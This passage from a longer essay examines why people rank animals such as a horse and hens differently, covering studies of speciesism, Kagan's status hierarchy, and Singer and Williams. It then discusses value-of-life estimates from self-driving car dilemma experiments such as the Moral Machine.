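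None of this applies to a horse and a hen, so beliefs about their minds might explain more of the difference in how people rank them. The best evidence comes from *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025), because its participants compared animals directly with one another. In one experiment, 163 British psychology students read about two criminals, each holding a victim. Some students read that the criminals would kill their victims painlessly, and others read that they would torture their victims and let them go. For every pairing of seven victims, the students said which criminal they would stop, whose act was worse, who was more evil and who deserved more punishment. A positive score in the table means that harming that victim usually seemed worse than harming the others.

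| Victim | Perceived ability to feel (1–5) | Torture | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Orangutan | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Cow | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Octopus | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Pigeon | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The species fall in exactly the same order for torture as for perceived feeling. Once the researchers accounted for perceived feeling, whether the victim was human made no further difference to judgements of torture, though it made a clear difference to judgements of killing. Perceived intelligence did not help to predict the judgements, but students who thought an animal clever nearly always thought it sensitive too, so the researchers could barely distinguish the effects of the two beliefs.

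Cow and pigeon, a large mammal and a bird, are the closest pair here to horse and hen. Students scored the cow about half a point higher than the pigeon for torture and a little over a quarter of a point higher for killing.

Myers and colleagues also asked whether it is worse to torture a victim or to kill it painlessly. In one experiment, 149 online participants thought torture was worse for an unspecified animal, but leaned towards thinking killing was worse for an unspecified human. A second experiment, in which 161 students judged 11 kinds of human and 11 kinds of animal, only partly confirmed this. The students thought torture was worse for every kind of animal, but also for seven of the kinds of human, including a baby, a bus driver and the students themselves. They judged killing relatively worse the better they believed a victim could think, and torture relatively worse the more they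 believed it could feel. These beliefs about minds accounted for a little under half of the gap between judgements about humans and animals.

A neighbour who thought like these students would worry more about the pain the hens would feel in the fire than about the years of life they would lose. That would strengthen the case for saving the hens, because five of them would suffer.

Almost everyone agrees that the ability to suffer matters morally. If a hen feels less than a horse, a burn hurts the hen less, and the principle of equal consideration of interests already allows for that. Intelligence is harder to defend as a reason for ranking species. An intelligent animal may have more to enjoy and more plans that death would interrupt, but it doesn't follow that its pain counts for more. Intelligence can even reduce suffering, since a horse that understood that the vet's needle would be out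 in a second would fear it less.

A standard objection to ranking by intelligence is the argument from marginal cases. If intelligence decides who comes first, chimpanzees come before the patients in the experiment, and most people refuse to accept that. They then need another basis for putting humans first. The argument is much less awkward when the choice is between two animals. Suppose a foal has brain damage that leaves it less aware than an ordinary hen. Anyone who ranks animals by their minds should then save the hen, and many people could probably accept that. But they would have to look at the individual animals and use "horse" and "hen" only as rough guides.

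### Kagan's hierarchy of status

Kagan thinks mental capacities matter in a second way. In *How to Count Animals*, he argues that animals with more developed minds have a higher moral status, and that the same amount of welfare counts for more in a being of higher status. On this view, a neighbour in the barn has to estimate how much each animal would lose and then give more weight to the losses of animals with higher status.

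Suppose a chicken-year is worth 0.9 of a horse-year, roughly in line with the welfare ranges in *Weighing Animal Welfare*. The five chickens would lose 18 units (5 × 4 × 0.9) and the horse 15, so a utilitarian would save the chickens. If the horse has a status weight of 1 and each chicken has a weight of 0.5, the chickens' loss counts for only 9 against the horse's 15, and the neighbour should save the horse.

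Any weight for the chickens below about 0.83 has the same effect. But the idea of a hierarchy doesn't determine whether the weight should be 0.95, 0.5 or 0.01. Kagan believes that people value animals far too little, and calls the result a "moral horror of unspeakable proportions". As Kahane and Caviola report, critics have pointed out that his theory is compatible with the attitude he condemns, because someone can accept the hierarchy and place hens almost at the bottom.

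Kagan's main argument for a hierarchy concerns fairness. Many people think that helping someone matters more the worse off she is. Even a flourishing mouse has far less welfare than most humans. If mice and humans had the same status, the mice would almost always be worse off, so helping them would take priority over helping people in serious need. He finds this absurd and concludes that a mouse's claims must count for less.

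An egalitarian, who thinks that equal amounts of welfare matter equally whoever has them, can reject the other half of the argument. A contented mouse isn't deprived by lacking a human life, any more than a person is deprived by being unable to live for a thousand years. If being badly off means falling short of what one could have had, mice have no special claim to help. A utilitarian can go further and deny that the welfare of the worse off deserves extra weight.

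Egalitarians also accuse the hierarchy of double counting. A hen's simpler mind has already reduced the value of its year from 1 to 0.9, and the status weight then reduces it again for the same reason. If the status weight were also 0.9, the chickens would have 16.2 units and would still outweigh the horse. The hierarchy favors the horse only if the gap in status is wider than the gap in how much the animals have to gain from life.

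A defender can reply that counting one fact twice isn't always a mistake, because it may matter in two ways. A surgeon's skill makes an operation both shorter and safer, and a patient may value both. Welfare and status can also depend on different capacities. How strongly an animal feels affects its welfare, whereas its status might depend on self-awareness or the ability to make choices. These replies answer the charge of double counting, but they don't show that status exists.

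An egalitarian can object with a case in which the harms are equal. Suppose the horse and one hen have burns that are equally painful and will last equally long, and there is ointment for only one. On Kagan's view, the horse should get it. But the pain feels just the same to the hen, so it's difficult to say why it should matter less. Few people think a professor's toothache counts for more than a labourer's because the professor has the more developed mind.

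Kagan answers cases like the toothache by using a few broad levels of status in practice, so that ordinary differences between people don't affect how much they count. But if the levels are broad, a horse and a hen might share one, and the horse would lose its advantage. There is also no obvious reason for the hierarchy to stop at humans. If creatures with far greater minds than ours existed, their toothaches would come before ours.

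### Companions, workers and food

People's beliefs about animals' minds may depend on what they use the animals for. English-speaking countries mostly treat horses as companions and chickens as food, and the difference appears in ordinary language. In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) analysed billions of words from conversations, films, books and websites, using a method that places words from similar contexts close together on a kind of map. They measured how close the names of animals were to words such as "care" and "sympathy", compared with "apathy" and "neglect", and did the same for words about value and worthlessness.

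The companion group included horses, cats and dogs, and the food group included chickens, pigs and cows. Companion words were closer than food words to the words for concern, by 0.42 standard deviations, and to the words for value, by 0.75. This is weak evidence about horses, since only two of the ten companion words were "horse" and "horses". "Chicken", "lamb" and "turkey" also name meat, which affects the words around them. Food animal words were closer to the words for concern than dolphin and chimpanzee words were, perhaps because farmers have to look after livestock.

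Psychologists theorize that people care less about food animals to ease their discomfort about eating them. Most people don't want to hurt animals, yet they eat them, and this conflict causes a discomfort called cognitive dissonance. *Utilitarianism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Jaquet, Gouiran and Cova, 2022) explains that people can relieve it by denying that the animals matter much. An easy way to do that is to believe that the animals have little mental life.

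In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), by Brock Bastian and three colleagues, meat-eaters credited a cow or a sheep with less of a mind after reading that it was going to the slaughterhouse than when they read that it was moving to another field. In a 2011 experiment by Boyka Bratanova, Steve Loughnan and Bastian, people read about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, and those who learned that local people eat it thought it was less able to suffer. The participants had presumably never eaten tree kangaroo, so they had no guilt to relieve. The label "food" may be enough to lower people's estimate of an animal's mind.

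In the experiment with chimpanzees and impaired patients, the more strongly participants agreed with speciesist statements, the more intelligent they judged the human patients to be (a correlation of 0.41), although everyone had read the same description. These participants may likewise have decided that the patients mattered first, and then judged their intelligence to fit that decision.

So when someone says that hens hardly feel anything, her opinion deserves less trust if she eats them. It deserves more if it agrees with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's diet, such as studies of how birds respond to painkillers. Still, motivated denial can't explain everything. The British students ranked pigeons and ants below cows, and few of them can have eaten either. Myers and colleagues also found that an animal's perceived mind still had an effect after accounting for whether it lives on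 farms.

Being raised for food is a very weak reason to rank a hen below other animals, because it describes only what people intend to do with the hen. Breeding an animal for a purpose doesn't change what it can feel. Farmers in some countries raise horses for meat, and those horses have as much to lose in a fire as the horses that children ride.

### What people owe to animals in their care

A better defence appeals to special obligations, which are duties a person has to some individuals and not others because of her history with them. Such duties don't imply that the two groups differ in moral status.

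Data from Caviola and colleagues suggest that people distinguish the two ideas. Participants felt much closer to their own dogs (7.45 on a nine-point scale) than to strangers from a distant country (2.67). Yet they thought it more wrong to kill one stranger to save five other strangers (3.04, where lower scores mean more wrong) than to kill one of their dogs to save five of their other dogs (4.22). The evidence is only suggestive, because people would also care about the five dogs in danger.

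Bonds influence people's rescue choices, as the survey about pets and tourists showed, and many philosophers would allow them some influence. In the barn, the chickens stand to lose 18 units and the horse 15, so an owner could justify saving her horse if she may give its interests slightly more than 1.2 times their normal weight. That seems a small allowance for someone who has fed and ridden the horse for ten years. If a hundred chickens were in danger, they would lose 360 units and the multiplier would have to exceed 24, which few people would defend.

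But a bond of this kind justifies very little of what people mean by ranking species. It gives one person a reason to favour one particular animal, and someone who had hand-reared the hens would have a reason to favour them instead.

Dependence is a broader basis for special obligations. In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), Clare Palmer argues that people usually have no duty to rescue wild animals from natural dangers but do have duties to help domesticated ones, because humans have bred them to be dependent and placed them where they cannot help themselves. For example, a hen in a burning barn cannot fly out as a wild bird could, because somebody put it in a crate. The argument gives everyone involved in keeping animals a reason to help them, even without affection.

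If people owe a debt to animals they have made vulnerable, they owe hens a great deal, so this argument also fails to favour the horse. Breeders have altered the laying hen at least as much as the horse. She may lay around 300 eggs a year, while her wild ancestor laid perhaps a dozen, and most hens spend their lives in buildings they can't leave. Gratitude for service leads to a similar result, because a hen has also supplied her owners with food for most of her life.

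People often have real relationships with horses, which could be a reason to favor them, but people chose which animals to befriend and which to keep in crates. A mother who ignored one of her two children could not excuse leaving that child in a fire by saying they had no bond. Similarly, if people have a duty to an animal because they took control of its life, they still have that duty when they neglect the animal.

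### Rarity and charm

Rarity raises the question of whether people value a species or its members. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* offers a good way to tell these apart, a trolley problem for conservationists. The runaway trolley stands for an environmental change, and the animals on the two tracks are those that will suffer under one policy or another. In the simplest version, a lake is drying out and many beavers will die unless a river is diverted, which would kill a smaller, separate group of beavers. Because both groups are the same species, only the numbers and the act of intervening can affect the choice.

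Conservationists may want to wipe out a large population of house mice on an island to save a small colony of a rare seabird. Someone who values individual animals will look at how many of each would die, while someone who values species will look at what share of each species lives on the island.

Changing one fact shows whether a person is concerned for the species or for the individual animals. Suppose an island has 50 seabirds and 5,000 mice, and a person would kill the mice to save the birds. She then learns that a million more of the same seabirds live elsewhere. The 50 birds have as much to lose as before, so if she now spares the mice, she was protecting the species. If instead only one bird were left anywhere, saving it would give it some more years of life but could not save the species.

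People who think a species has value in itself, a view called ecocentrism, can have a reason to save a rare animal first, though not for that animal's own sake. Rarity also varies by place. The sea lamprey is invasive in some waters and endangered in its native range, though it has the same capacities in both.

Rarity is almost irrelevant in the barn case because neither horses nor chickens are endangered. The world has tens of millions of horses and tens of billions of chickens. People also may not care much about rarity, since it had only a slight influence in the early surveys of American students.

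A preference for charming animals is easy to mistake for concern about rare ones, because some animals, such as pandas, are both. Someone who cared only about the survival of the species should be especially willing to sacrifice ten pandas to save 100. In the vaccine study, people were a little less willing to do this with pandas than with pigs, which suggests they were protecting individual animals they found lovable.

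Attractive animals bring benefits. People enjoy looking at horses, and *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* discusses selling the right to hunt a few charismatic animals to pay for protecting many others. These benefits go to spectators, or to other animals through the money spectators and hunters pay. They don't give the attractive animal a stronger claim of its own, just as a drowning man's good looks give a lifeguard no reason to save him first.

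### Loyalty to one's own species

Some people would reject this search for a further reason. Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans as humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). In a passage that Caviola and colleagues quote, he observes that creatures get certain treatment "simply because they belong to a certain category, the human species", which he thought was a perfectly good reason.

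Singer has argued since *Animal Liberation* that favoring a being because of its species is no better than racism. Race and species are both biological groupings. If two beings have equally strong interests, a difference in grouping is no reason to satisfy one being's interests and ignore the other's.

Williams saw a difference between racism and favouring humans. Racists usually support their preference with claims about the intelligence or character of the people they despise, as though they knew that race alone was not enough. In his view, "It's a human being" needs no such support. Williams also denied that there is any neutral point of view from which to complain that humans favour themselves, since the universe has no preferences and people judge the matter by human values.

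Williams illustrated this with a story about wise, fair and well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would go better if they removed the human race. He thought that a human who examined their reasoning, found it sound and offered to help would have missed something, and that the appropriate question would be "Which side are you on?"

In his reply to Williams, Singer pointed out that people have often asked that question in wars and racial conflicts, usually to silence anyone who doubted the cause. The question presupposes that loyalty to the group is justified. Offering no excuses for the preference is not much of a defence either. A racist who admitted that he simply preferred his own race, and made no claims about anyone's intelligence, would be just as racist as others, though more honest than most.

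Loyalty to humanity may also be less deep than Williams supposed. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, cites David Hume's remark that people have no love of mankind "merely as such", and offers an evolutionary explanation. Natural selection favours care for relatives, members of a small group and those who reciprocate. Competition between whole species is too slow and too rare to produce concern for others just because they are human. However, participants in the puppy experiment did seem to protect strangers who could no longer think, feel or return a favour, perhaps because culture taught them to. Singer's point weakens Williams's picture of human nature more than his moral claim, because a loyalty can be justified even if evolution did not produce it.

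Even if Williams is right, his argument doesn't help the neighbour choose between the animals in the barn, because she is neither a horse nor a hen. She stands outside both groups, which he said nobody could do in the story of the aliens. Neither animal is on her side in the relevant sense, so she can compare their interests without betraying anyone.

His defenders could try to extend the loyalty to horses before hens because horses, as mammals, are more closely related to people. But rats and mice are more closely related to people than horses are, and almost nobody would save a rat before a horse for that reason. Similarity of mind or feeling would be a more plausible basis, but then the ranking depends on mental capacity rather than species. His defenders could also argue that horses have shared human life so closely that they have become honorary members of the group. That repeats the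 argument from bonds and dependence, and hens have lived with people for thousands of years too.

Someone who ranks the horse first only because it is a horse therefore can't use Williams's defence. She would need to show that being a horse is enough to deserve loyalty from members of another species, and it's hard to see how she could.

### Whether the origins of a ranking discredit it

A debunking argument tries to show that the causes of a judgement give nobody any reason to believe it, rather than assessing the reasons offered for it. If a man learns that he distrusts his new colleague only because she resembles a school bully, he should stop trusting that feeling, even though she may turn out to be dishonest.

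Kahane and Caviola set out a debunking argument against the common view that humans matter far more than animals. It has two premises:

1. Judgements that put humans first reflect concern for species membership alone, and their causes are group self-interest, a liking for social dominance and discomfort about eating meat.
2. Species membership and belonging to the stronger group are irrelevant to moral status, and judgements caused by self-interest or discomfort are unlikely to be accurate.

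If both are true, the fact that most people put humans first is no evidence that humans should come first.

There is some evidence for the first premise. In a study of 257 people that Kahane and Caviola describe, those with more speciesist attitudes tended to be more racist (a correlation of 0.32) and more sexist (0.41), and to think that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones (0.42). They also cite François Jaquet, who says that meat-eaters express more speciesist beliefs after hearing ethical arguments for vegetarianism than after arguments about health.

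Correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained, and they may partly reflect how researchers measure speciesism. One widely used scale, which Caviola helped to develop, includes statements such as "It is morally acceptable to trade animals like possessions." Jaquet and colleagues gave it to 427 Americans, along with dilemmas in which harming someone would not reduce the total harm. People who scored as more speciesist were much more likely to approve of the harm (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation was only 0.17 with another scale, which more directly measures the belief that human interests should come before those of animals. So the first scale may measure general callousness as well as a belief about species, and callousness could produce the link with racism.

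Kahane and Caviola themselves call the first premise premature and too strong. Many factors shape these judgements, and some may be morally relevant. The Atlans, for example, got more protection when they could think and plan.

The premise explains even less well why people put horses above chickens. Human self-interest can explain why people put themselves first, but not why they prefer one of two animals that they dominate equally. Discomfort about eating meat is the best candidate, since it would lower the standing of chickens but not of horses. It can hardly be the only cause, given how low the students ranked pigeons and ants.

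An individual can test her own reasons more directly. Singer describes an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people immediately said it was wrong. They cited inbreeding or emotional damage, and kept their verdict even after remembering that the story excluded both. Someone who prefers the horse because "hens don't feel much" could ask whether she would still save the horse if she learned that hens feel a great deal. If she would, her belief about hens was not her real reason.

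Part of the second premise is uncontroversial, since nobody defends wishful thinking as a guide to what hens feel. But the premise also claims that species membership is irrelevant to moral status. Williams denied this, so an argument that assumes it can't persuade anyone who agrees with him. The psychological evidence shows that people care about membership in the human species, but it takes a moral argument to show that they shouldn't.

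For these reasons, Kahane and Caviola draw the more cautious conclusion that several biases widen the gap people see between humans and animals, and that the gap would be considerably smaller without them. Correcting for such biases could also change the choice in the barn. If someone gives hens a status weight of 0.5 partly because she is used to eating them, the corrected weight would only have to rise above 0.83 for the five hens to come first.

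The usual objection to debunking is that it discredits too much. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer argues that if common moral intuitions are a residue of evolution, there is no clear reason to give them any authority. But utilitarians rely on the intuition that pain is bad, which evolution explains at least as well as it explains love of one's children, since animals that didn't mind injury would soon have died. Kahane made this objection in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that horses come first, it also discredits the belief that a burning hen's pain is bad, and utilitarians then have no basis for counting that pain.

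Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer have replied that one principle survives, that everyone's good matters equally. They argue that evolution would not favour concern for distant strangers, so people who accept the principle must have reached it by reasoning. Kahane answers that impartiality alone is empty, because people who count everyone's good equally still need to know what is good. For that, he argues, utilitarians go back to their feelings about pleasure and pain.

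The reply also creates a problem for Singer's case against speciesism. He holds that evolution does not favor concern for humans merely because they are human. If a moral belief is more trustworthy when evolution can't explain it, this should support loyalty to the human species as much as it supports universal benevolence. Singer could say that loyalty to the species grew out of loyalty to small groups, but a critic could say the same about benevolence.

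Debunking is safer when applied to beliefs about facts. One can suspect that meat-eaters underestimate how much hens feel without doubting that pain is bad. The suspicion is based on experiments that detected a particular bias, and other evidence about hens can confirm or dispel it.

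## Estimating the value of animal lives from driving choices

The results of the exchange-rate surveys depended on the wording and on how researchers counted refusals. Another method shows people pairs of possible victims and asks which they would save, instead of asking for a number. Researchers then calculate the values that best predict those choices. These values form a value-of-life scale, with one number for each kind of victim. Several teams have applied the method to driving, because a self-driving car may one day have to hit one of two victims.

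### Two lanes and no brakes

*Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car. Each participant wore a headset and saw a suburban road with two lanes leading into fog. An obstacle appeared in each lane, and the participant chose a lane with the arrow keys. The car had no brakes, and the keys stopped working about 15 metres before impact so that nobody could avoid choosing by weaving between lanes. The screen went black just before the collision.

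The 17 obstacles were objects, single animals (including a dog, a goat, a boar and a deer), single people of different ages, and groups of humans and animals. An empty lane was an eighteenth option, included to measure how often people pressed the wrong key. This made 153 possible pairs. Each person made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second. The researchers dropped four participants, which left 909 choices at each speed, or about six for each pair. Nine choices are too few to estimate one person's values, so the team pooled everyone's answers.

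They dropped three of the four because more than half of their choices contradicted the model's predictions. These people may have misunderstood the task and steered into whatever they wanted to save. But removing people whose choices don't fit the model makes it look slightly better than it is.

Driving choices have one advantage over sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to infect ten pigs to save 100: the driver will hit something in either lane, so she cannot avoid doing harm by refusing to act. Her choice should therefore depend more on how she ranks the victims and less on a constraint against killing. She might still feel more responsible for a victim she swerves into than for one already in her path, and the model includes a term for this.

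### From choices to values

The model gives every obstacle a value, v, and uses the values to calculate the probability that the driver takes the left lane, which means hitting the left obstacle and sparing the right one:

- P(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−X)
- X = v(right) − v(left) + lane terms

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. One lane term accounts for a general preference for the left or right lane, and the other for a tendency to stay in or leave the starting lane. If the two obstacles have the same value and the lane terms are zero, X is zero and the probability is one half. The further the right obstacle's value rises above the left's, the closer the probability gets to 1. Logistic regression adjusts all the values together until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

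When drivers had four seconds to decide, the boy's estimated value was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. The difference is 0.64, so the model predicts that drivers who must hit one of them will spare the boy 65.5 per cent of the time (1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.64) = 0.655).

That prediction draws on every choice in which either figure appeared, including the boy against a goat or the man against an object, and can differ from what people did when they saw the two together. The woman's value was 1.79, a little below the man's, so the model predicted that drivers choosing between them would hit the man 41.8 per cent of the time. They hit him in four out of five such choices. Five choices are weak evidence, but the researchers mention an earlier study in which people also sacrificed men more often than women.

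The term for the starting lane was 0.47 in one version of the model, which Sütfeld and colleagues interpret as a reluctance to change lanes. With a term of that size, a driver choosing between two obstacles of equal value stays in her lane about 62 per cent of the time. The differences in value between people and animals were far larger. The model uses the same term for every victim, so it assumes that the reluctance to change lanes is the same whether the driver would swerve into a dog or a boar.

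### Whether the dog counts for more than the boar

The researchers tested whether a single value for each obstacle was too simple, or more detailed than necessary, by comparing it with two alternatives. One had a separate number for each of the 153 pairs of obstacles. The other had only five values, for an empty lane, objects, single animals, single people and groups.

| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct predictions, 4 seconds | Correct predictions, 1 second |
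|---|---|---|---|
| One number for each pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each of five categories | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The counts include the two lane terms. To calculate these percentages, the team fitted each model to nine tenths of the choices, used it to predict the remaining tenth, and repeated this for every tenth. The pair model did worst because it had only about six choices for estimating each number, and it fitted random variation in those choices as if it reflected real preferences.

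The other two models were almost equally accurate, so the researchers chose between them with the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each added parameter. The five-category model scored better at both speeds. It treats all single animals alike, so if a dog stands in one lane and a boar in the other, the model can predict the choice only from the lanes.

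This doesn't show that people value a dog and a boar equally. Most of the 153 pairs mixed categories, such as a person and an animal, and a model can predict those choices without distinguishing one animal from another. The dog, goat, boar and deer form only six pairs, which would account for about 36 of the 909 choices. The scoring rule also penalizes added detail heavily. On its standard formula, each extra number adds a penalty of about 6.8 points, so the 13 extra numbers in the single-obstacle model added 89. That model's score was only 60 points worse, so it fit the choices more closely, but not by enough to offset the penalty.

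In the single-obstacle model, the dog, the only common pet among the animals, had the highest value of any of them. Its rank fits the preference for dogs over pigs in the boat study. Sütfeld and colleagues expect that a larger experiment would confirm some differences within the categories. But they showed only one version of each obstacle, so drivers may have responded to that particular dog's appearance.

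In the pair model, drivers with four seconds to decide tended to spare the goat over the boar, the boar over the deer, and the deer over the goat. No value-of-life scale can reproduce this cycle, because if a goat is worth more than a boar and a boar is worth more than a deer, the goat must also be worth more than the deer.

Chance could easily have produced the circle. If people had no preference among the three animals, each pair would be a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations of results form a circle. Pooling people's choices can also create a circle even when each person is consistent. Suppose one driver ranks the animals goat, boar, deer, another ranks them boar, deer, goat, and a third ranks them deer, goat, boar. Two of the three prefer the goat to the boar, two prefer the boar to the deer, and two prefer the deer to the goat. The circle is therefore poor evidence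 that any individual's preferences are circular, but it does suggest that a single scale for the public may not match any one person's values.

### Why the values are not exchange rates

The model uses only differences between values, so dividing one value by another cannot show that a boy is worth 1.3 men. Adding the same amount to every value leaves all the model's predictions unchanged but can make the ratios almost anything. If a driving experiment gave a horse a value of 1.5 and a hen 0.5, the ratio would be 3. Adding 1 to both values would reduce it to about 1.7 without changing the difference between them.

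| Invented scale | Horse | Hen | Horse spared over one hen | Horse ÷ hen | Five hens added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 subtracted from each | 1.1 | 0.1 | 73% | 11 | 0.5 |
| 10 added to each | 11.5 | 10.5 | 73% | 1.1 | 52.5 |

The three scales fit the same choices equally well. But if a programmer valued five hens at five times one hen and compared that with the value of one horse, the car would save the hens using the top or bottom scale and the horse using the middle one.

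Setting the value of the empty lane at zero does not solve the problem, even though an empty lane contains nobody to harm. Nearly everyone steers into an empty lane when the other is blocked, whatever is blocking it. In the experiment, participants with four seconds to respond hit the only obstacle in 2.8 per cent of such trials, presumably by mistake. The estimated distance between the empty lane and the obstacles therefore depends partly on these mistakes, which have nothing to do with how much people value an animal's life.

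The size of the difference between two estimated values shows how reliably people save one victim over the other, so it can be large even when they value the two almost equally. If every driver valued a horse slightly more than a hen and never pressed the wrong key, they would save the horse every time, and the model would estimate very different values for the two. When drivers had one second to choose instead of four, the whole range of estimated values shrank by half. Less reliable choices explain this better than a change in how much drivers valued the victims.

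Choices between single victims also don't show how the number of victims affects the decision. A driver who would save one horse over one hen, but not over two, makes the same choice in this experiment as a driver who would save the horse over a thousand hens. The experiment did include groups, which people were especially keen to save, but the model gave each group its own value instead of calculating it from the values of its members. Sütfeld and colleagues list the treatment of groups as an open question.

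They suggest that value-of-life scales could help a car choose between almost certainly killing a dog and taking a 5 per cent risk of injuring a person. If the car multiplies each harm by its probability, it should risk the injury if that injury is less than 20 times as bad as the dog's death. The scale from this experiment cannot provide that ratio. Researchers would have to vary the risks as well as the victims and fit a new model to the answers.

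### When one lane holds more victims

Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, varied the number of potential victims, all human, on a similar virtual road. The 189 participants had four seconds for each choice. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six adults stood in the other, between 94 and 96 per cent of participants spared the larger group, and the size of that group made no significant difference.

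The title calls this utilitarianism, but a simple head count predicts the same choices, as does almost any view on which two deaths are worse than one. A driver who thought six deaths only slightly worse than one would still hit the single adult. To learn how much weight she gives each additional victim, researchers have to put something different in the other lane and see how many victims it takes to change her choice.

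Two other parts of the experiment varied the number of people in danger. In one, a single adult stood on the pavement, where pedestrians expect to be safe, and between two and seven adults stood in the street. Most participants still drove onto the pavement. In the best-fitting model, the point at which participants switched to hitting the single adult was between two and three people in the street, so standing on the pavement gave that adult only a little extra protection. In the other part, participants could save between two and seven adults by driving off a cliff. The best-fitting switch point was between four and five adults, but about half the participants were willing to die even to save two.

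Participants were also fairly consistent. Changing 2.6 per cent of the pavement choices and 5.2 per cent of the cliff choices would have made everyone fit a simple rule with one switch point. Part of this consistency is trivial, because a person who always chooses the same side fits the rule automatically. The stakes were less clear than the researchers intended, because the car travelled at 36 kilometres an hour and some participants said afterwards that this was too slow to kill anyone. One had driven into the group to stop the car before the cliff, expecting to cause injuries but no deaths.

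The same design could measure an exchange rate between animals. Each driver would see a horse in one lane and 1, 2, 5, 10 or 50 hens in the other, and the number of hens at which she switched would be her rate. The researchers would need to record each driver's rate separately, since an average can hide a split like the one at the cliff.

### Forty million decisions about cats, dogs and people

The Moral Machine, an online game about a car with failed brakes, is less realistic than a headset experiment but reached far more players. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Each session presents 13 crashes, each with two possible outcomes shown as simple drawings, and the player clicks on the outcome she prefers. The victims are drawn from 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a doctor,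 a homeless person and a criminal. Only two of the characters are animals, a dog and a cat.

The researchers studied nine features, such as the victims' age and whether they were crossing legally, and measured how much each one changed the chance of being spared. Being young instead of old raised that chance by 49 percentage points, so in a choice between the two, the young were spared about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25. Only being human instead of a pet and belonging to the larger group had stronger effects. Staying on course instead of swerving had a weak effect.

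These strong effects for species and number come from separate crashes, and players almost never had to trade one against the other. In the two crashes per session that tested species, each side had the same number of victims, for example three pets against three people. In the two that tested number, both sides had the same characters and one side had extra ones, for example a man and a dog against a man, a dog and a girl, so a player could save more lives without giving up anything she valued. Only the one fully random crash in each session could present a trade, such as five dogs against one woman. The two effects therefore do not show how many dogs a typical player would treat as equal to a person.

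When Awad and colleagues compared each character with an ordinary adult, the cat came last, the criminal second to last and the dog third to last. This ranking doesn't directly compare dogs with criminals, because the two usually faced different opponents. In the species crashes, the dog could face any of the 18 human characters, while other crashes pitted criminals against more respectable people.

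Preferences also varied between countries. The researchers sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The "Southern" cluster, which includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, had a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the "Western" and "Eastern" clusters did. Players in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, with a correlation between 0.4 and 0.5. Within countries, more religious players were somewhat more inclined to save humans.

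The players chose to visit the website, and they do not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues think they resemble the internet users who will buy the first driverless cars. For questions about animals, the bigger limitation is that the only animals were cats and dogs, which are both companions. Even 40 million decisions therefore contain no evidence about horses or chickens, or about how people weigh a companion animal against a farmed one. Sütfeld's few dozen choices among a dog, a goat, a boar and a deer come closer to testing that comparison.

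### Letting people answer "treat them equally"

Both experiments force people to choose a victim. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this can make people appear to have preferences they don't hold. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how a self-driving car should treat different groups. Some could only choose which group the car should kill to save the other, and 87.7 per cent of them chose to save women over men. Others could also answer that the car should treat the two groups equally, and 97.9 per cent of them did. People still wanted the car to save many over few, but equal treatment was the most popular answer to every other question.

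The objection also applies to value-of-life scales. The predicted 65.5 per cent for sparing the boy over the man could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers to spare the boy, or that 31 per cent of drivers always spare him and the other 69 per cent have no preference and choose at random. A model fitted to pooled choices would give the same result in both cases. If the second explanation is right and drivers had been able to say they had no preference, the study might have concluded that most people want no distinction between the two.

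Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the one about equality, which made equality sound harmless. A car that treats children and old people equally will also kill some of each. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this worry and run a second study, with 843 people, in which the equality option also mentioned killing. The wording mattered, since equality's share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. But equality remained popular, and with 92.6 per cent choosing it for gender, the preference for women did not reappear.

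The dispute is easier to settle for animals. Bigman and Gray did not ask about humans and pets, but the Moral Machine's designers had relevant data. After finishing the game, players could adjust a set of sliders, where the midpoint meant no preference. Among 585,531 players who used the sliders, the preference for humans over pets remained strong, as did the preferences for saving more lives, younger lives and people crossing legally. The preference for people of high status disappeared. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was the same among players who had moved the relevant slider.

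People therefore seem to mean it when they put humans before pets. Participants in these studies could not answer that two kinds of animal should count equally. A survey that offered this option would have to define it, because treating the horse and the five hens in the barn equally could mean tossing a coin, counting each animal as one, or giving equal consideration to their interests.

### Headsets, text and haste

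Headset experiments are expensive, and a written question may work as well, though this seems to depend on the dilemma. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers and found large differences between the two methods for the footbridge version of the trolley case. In one experiment, 70 per cent pushed the man in virtual reality, while only 20 per cent endorsed doing so in a survey. The gap was smaller when participants only had to divert a trolley, at 95 against 76 per cent in one study.

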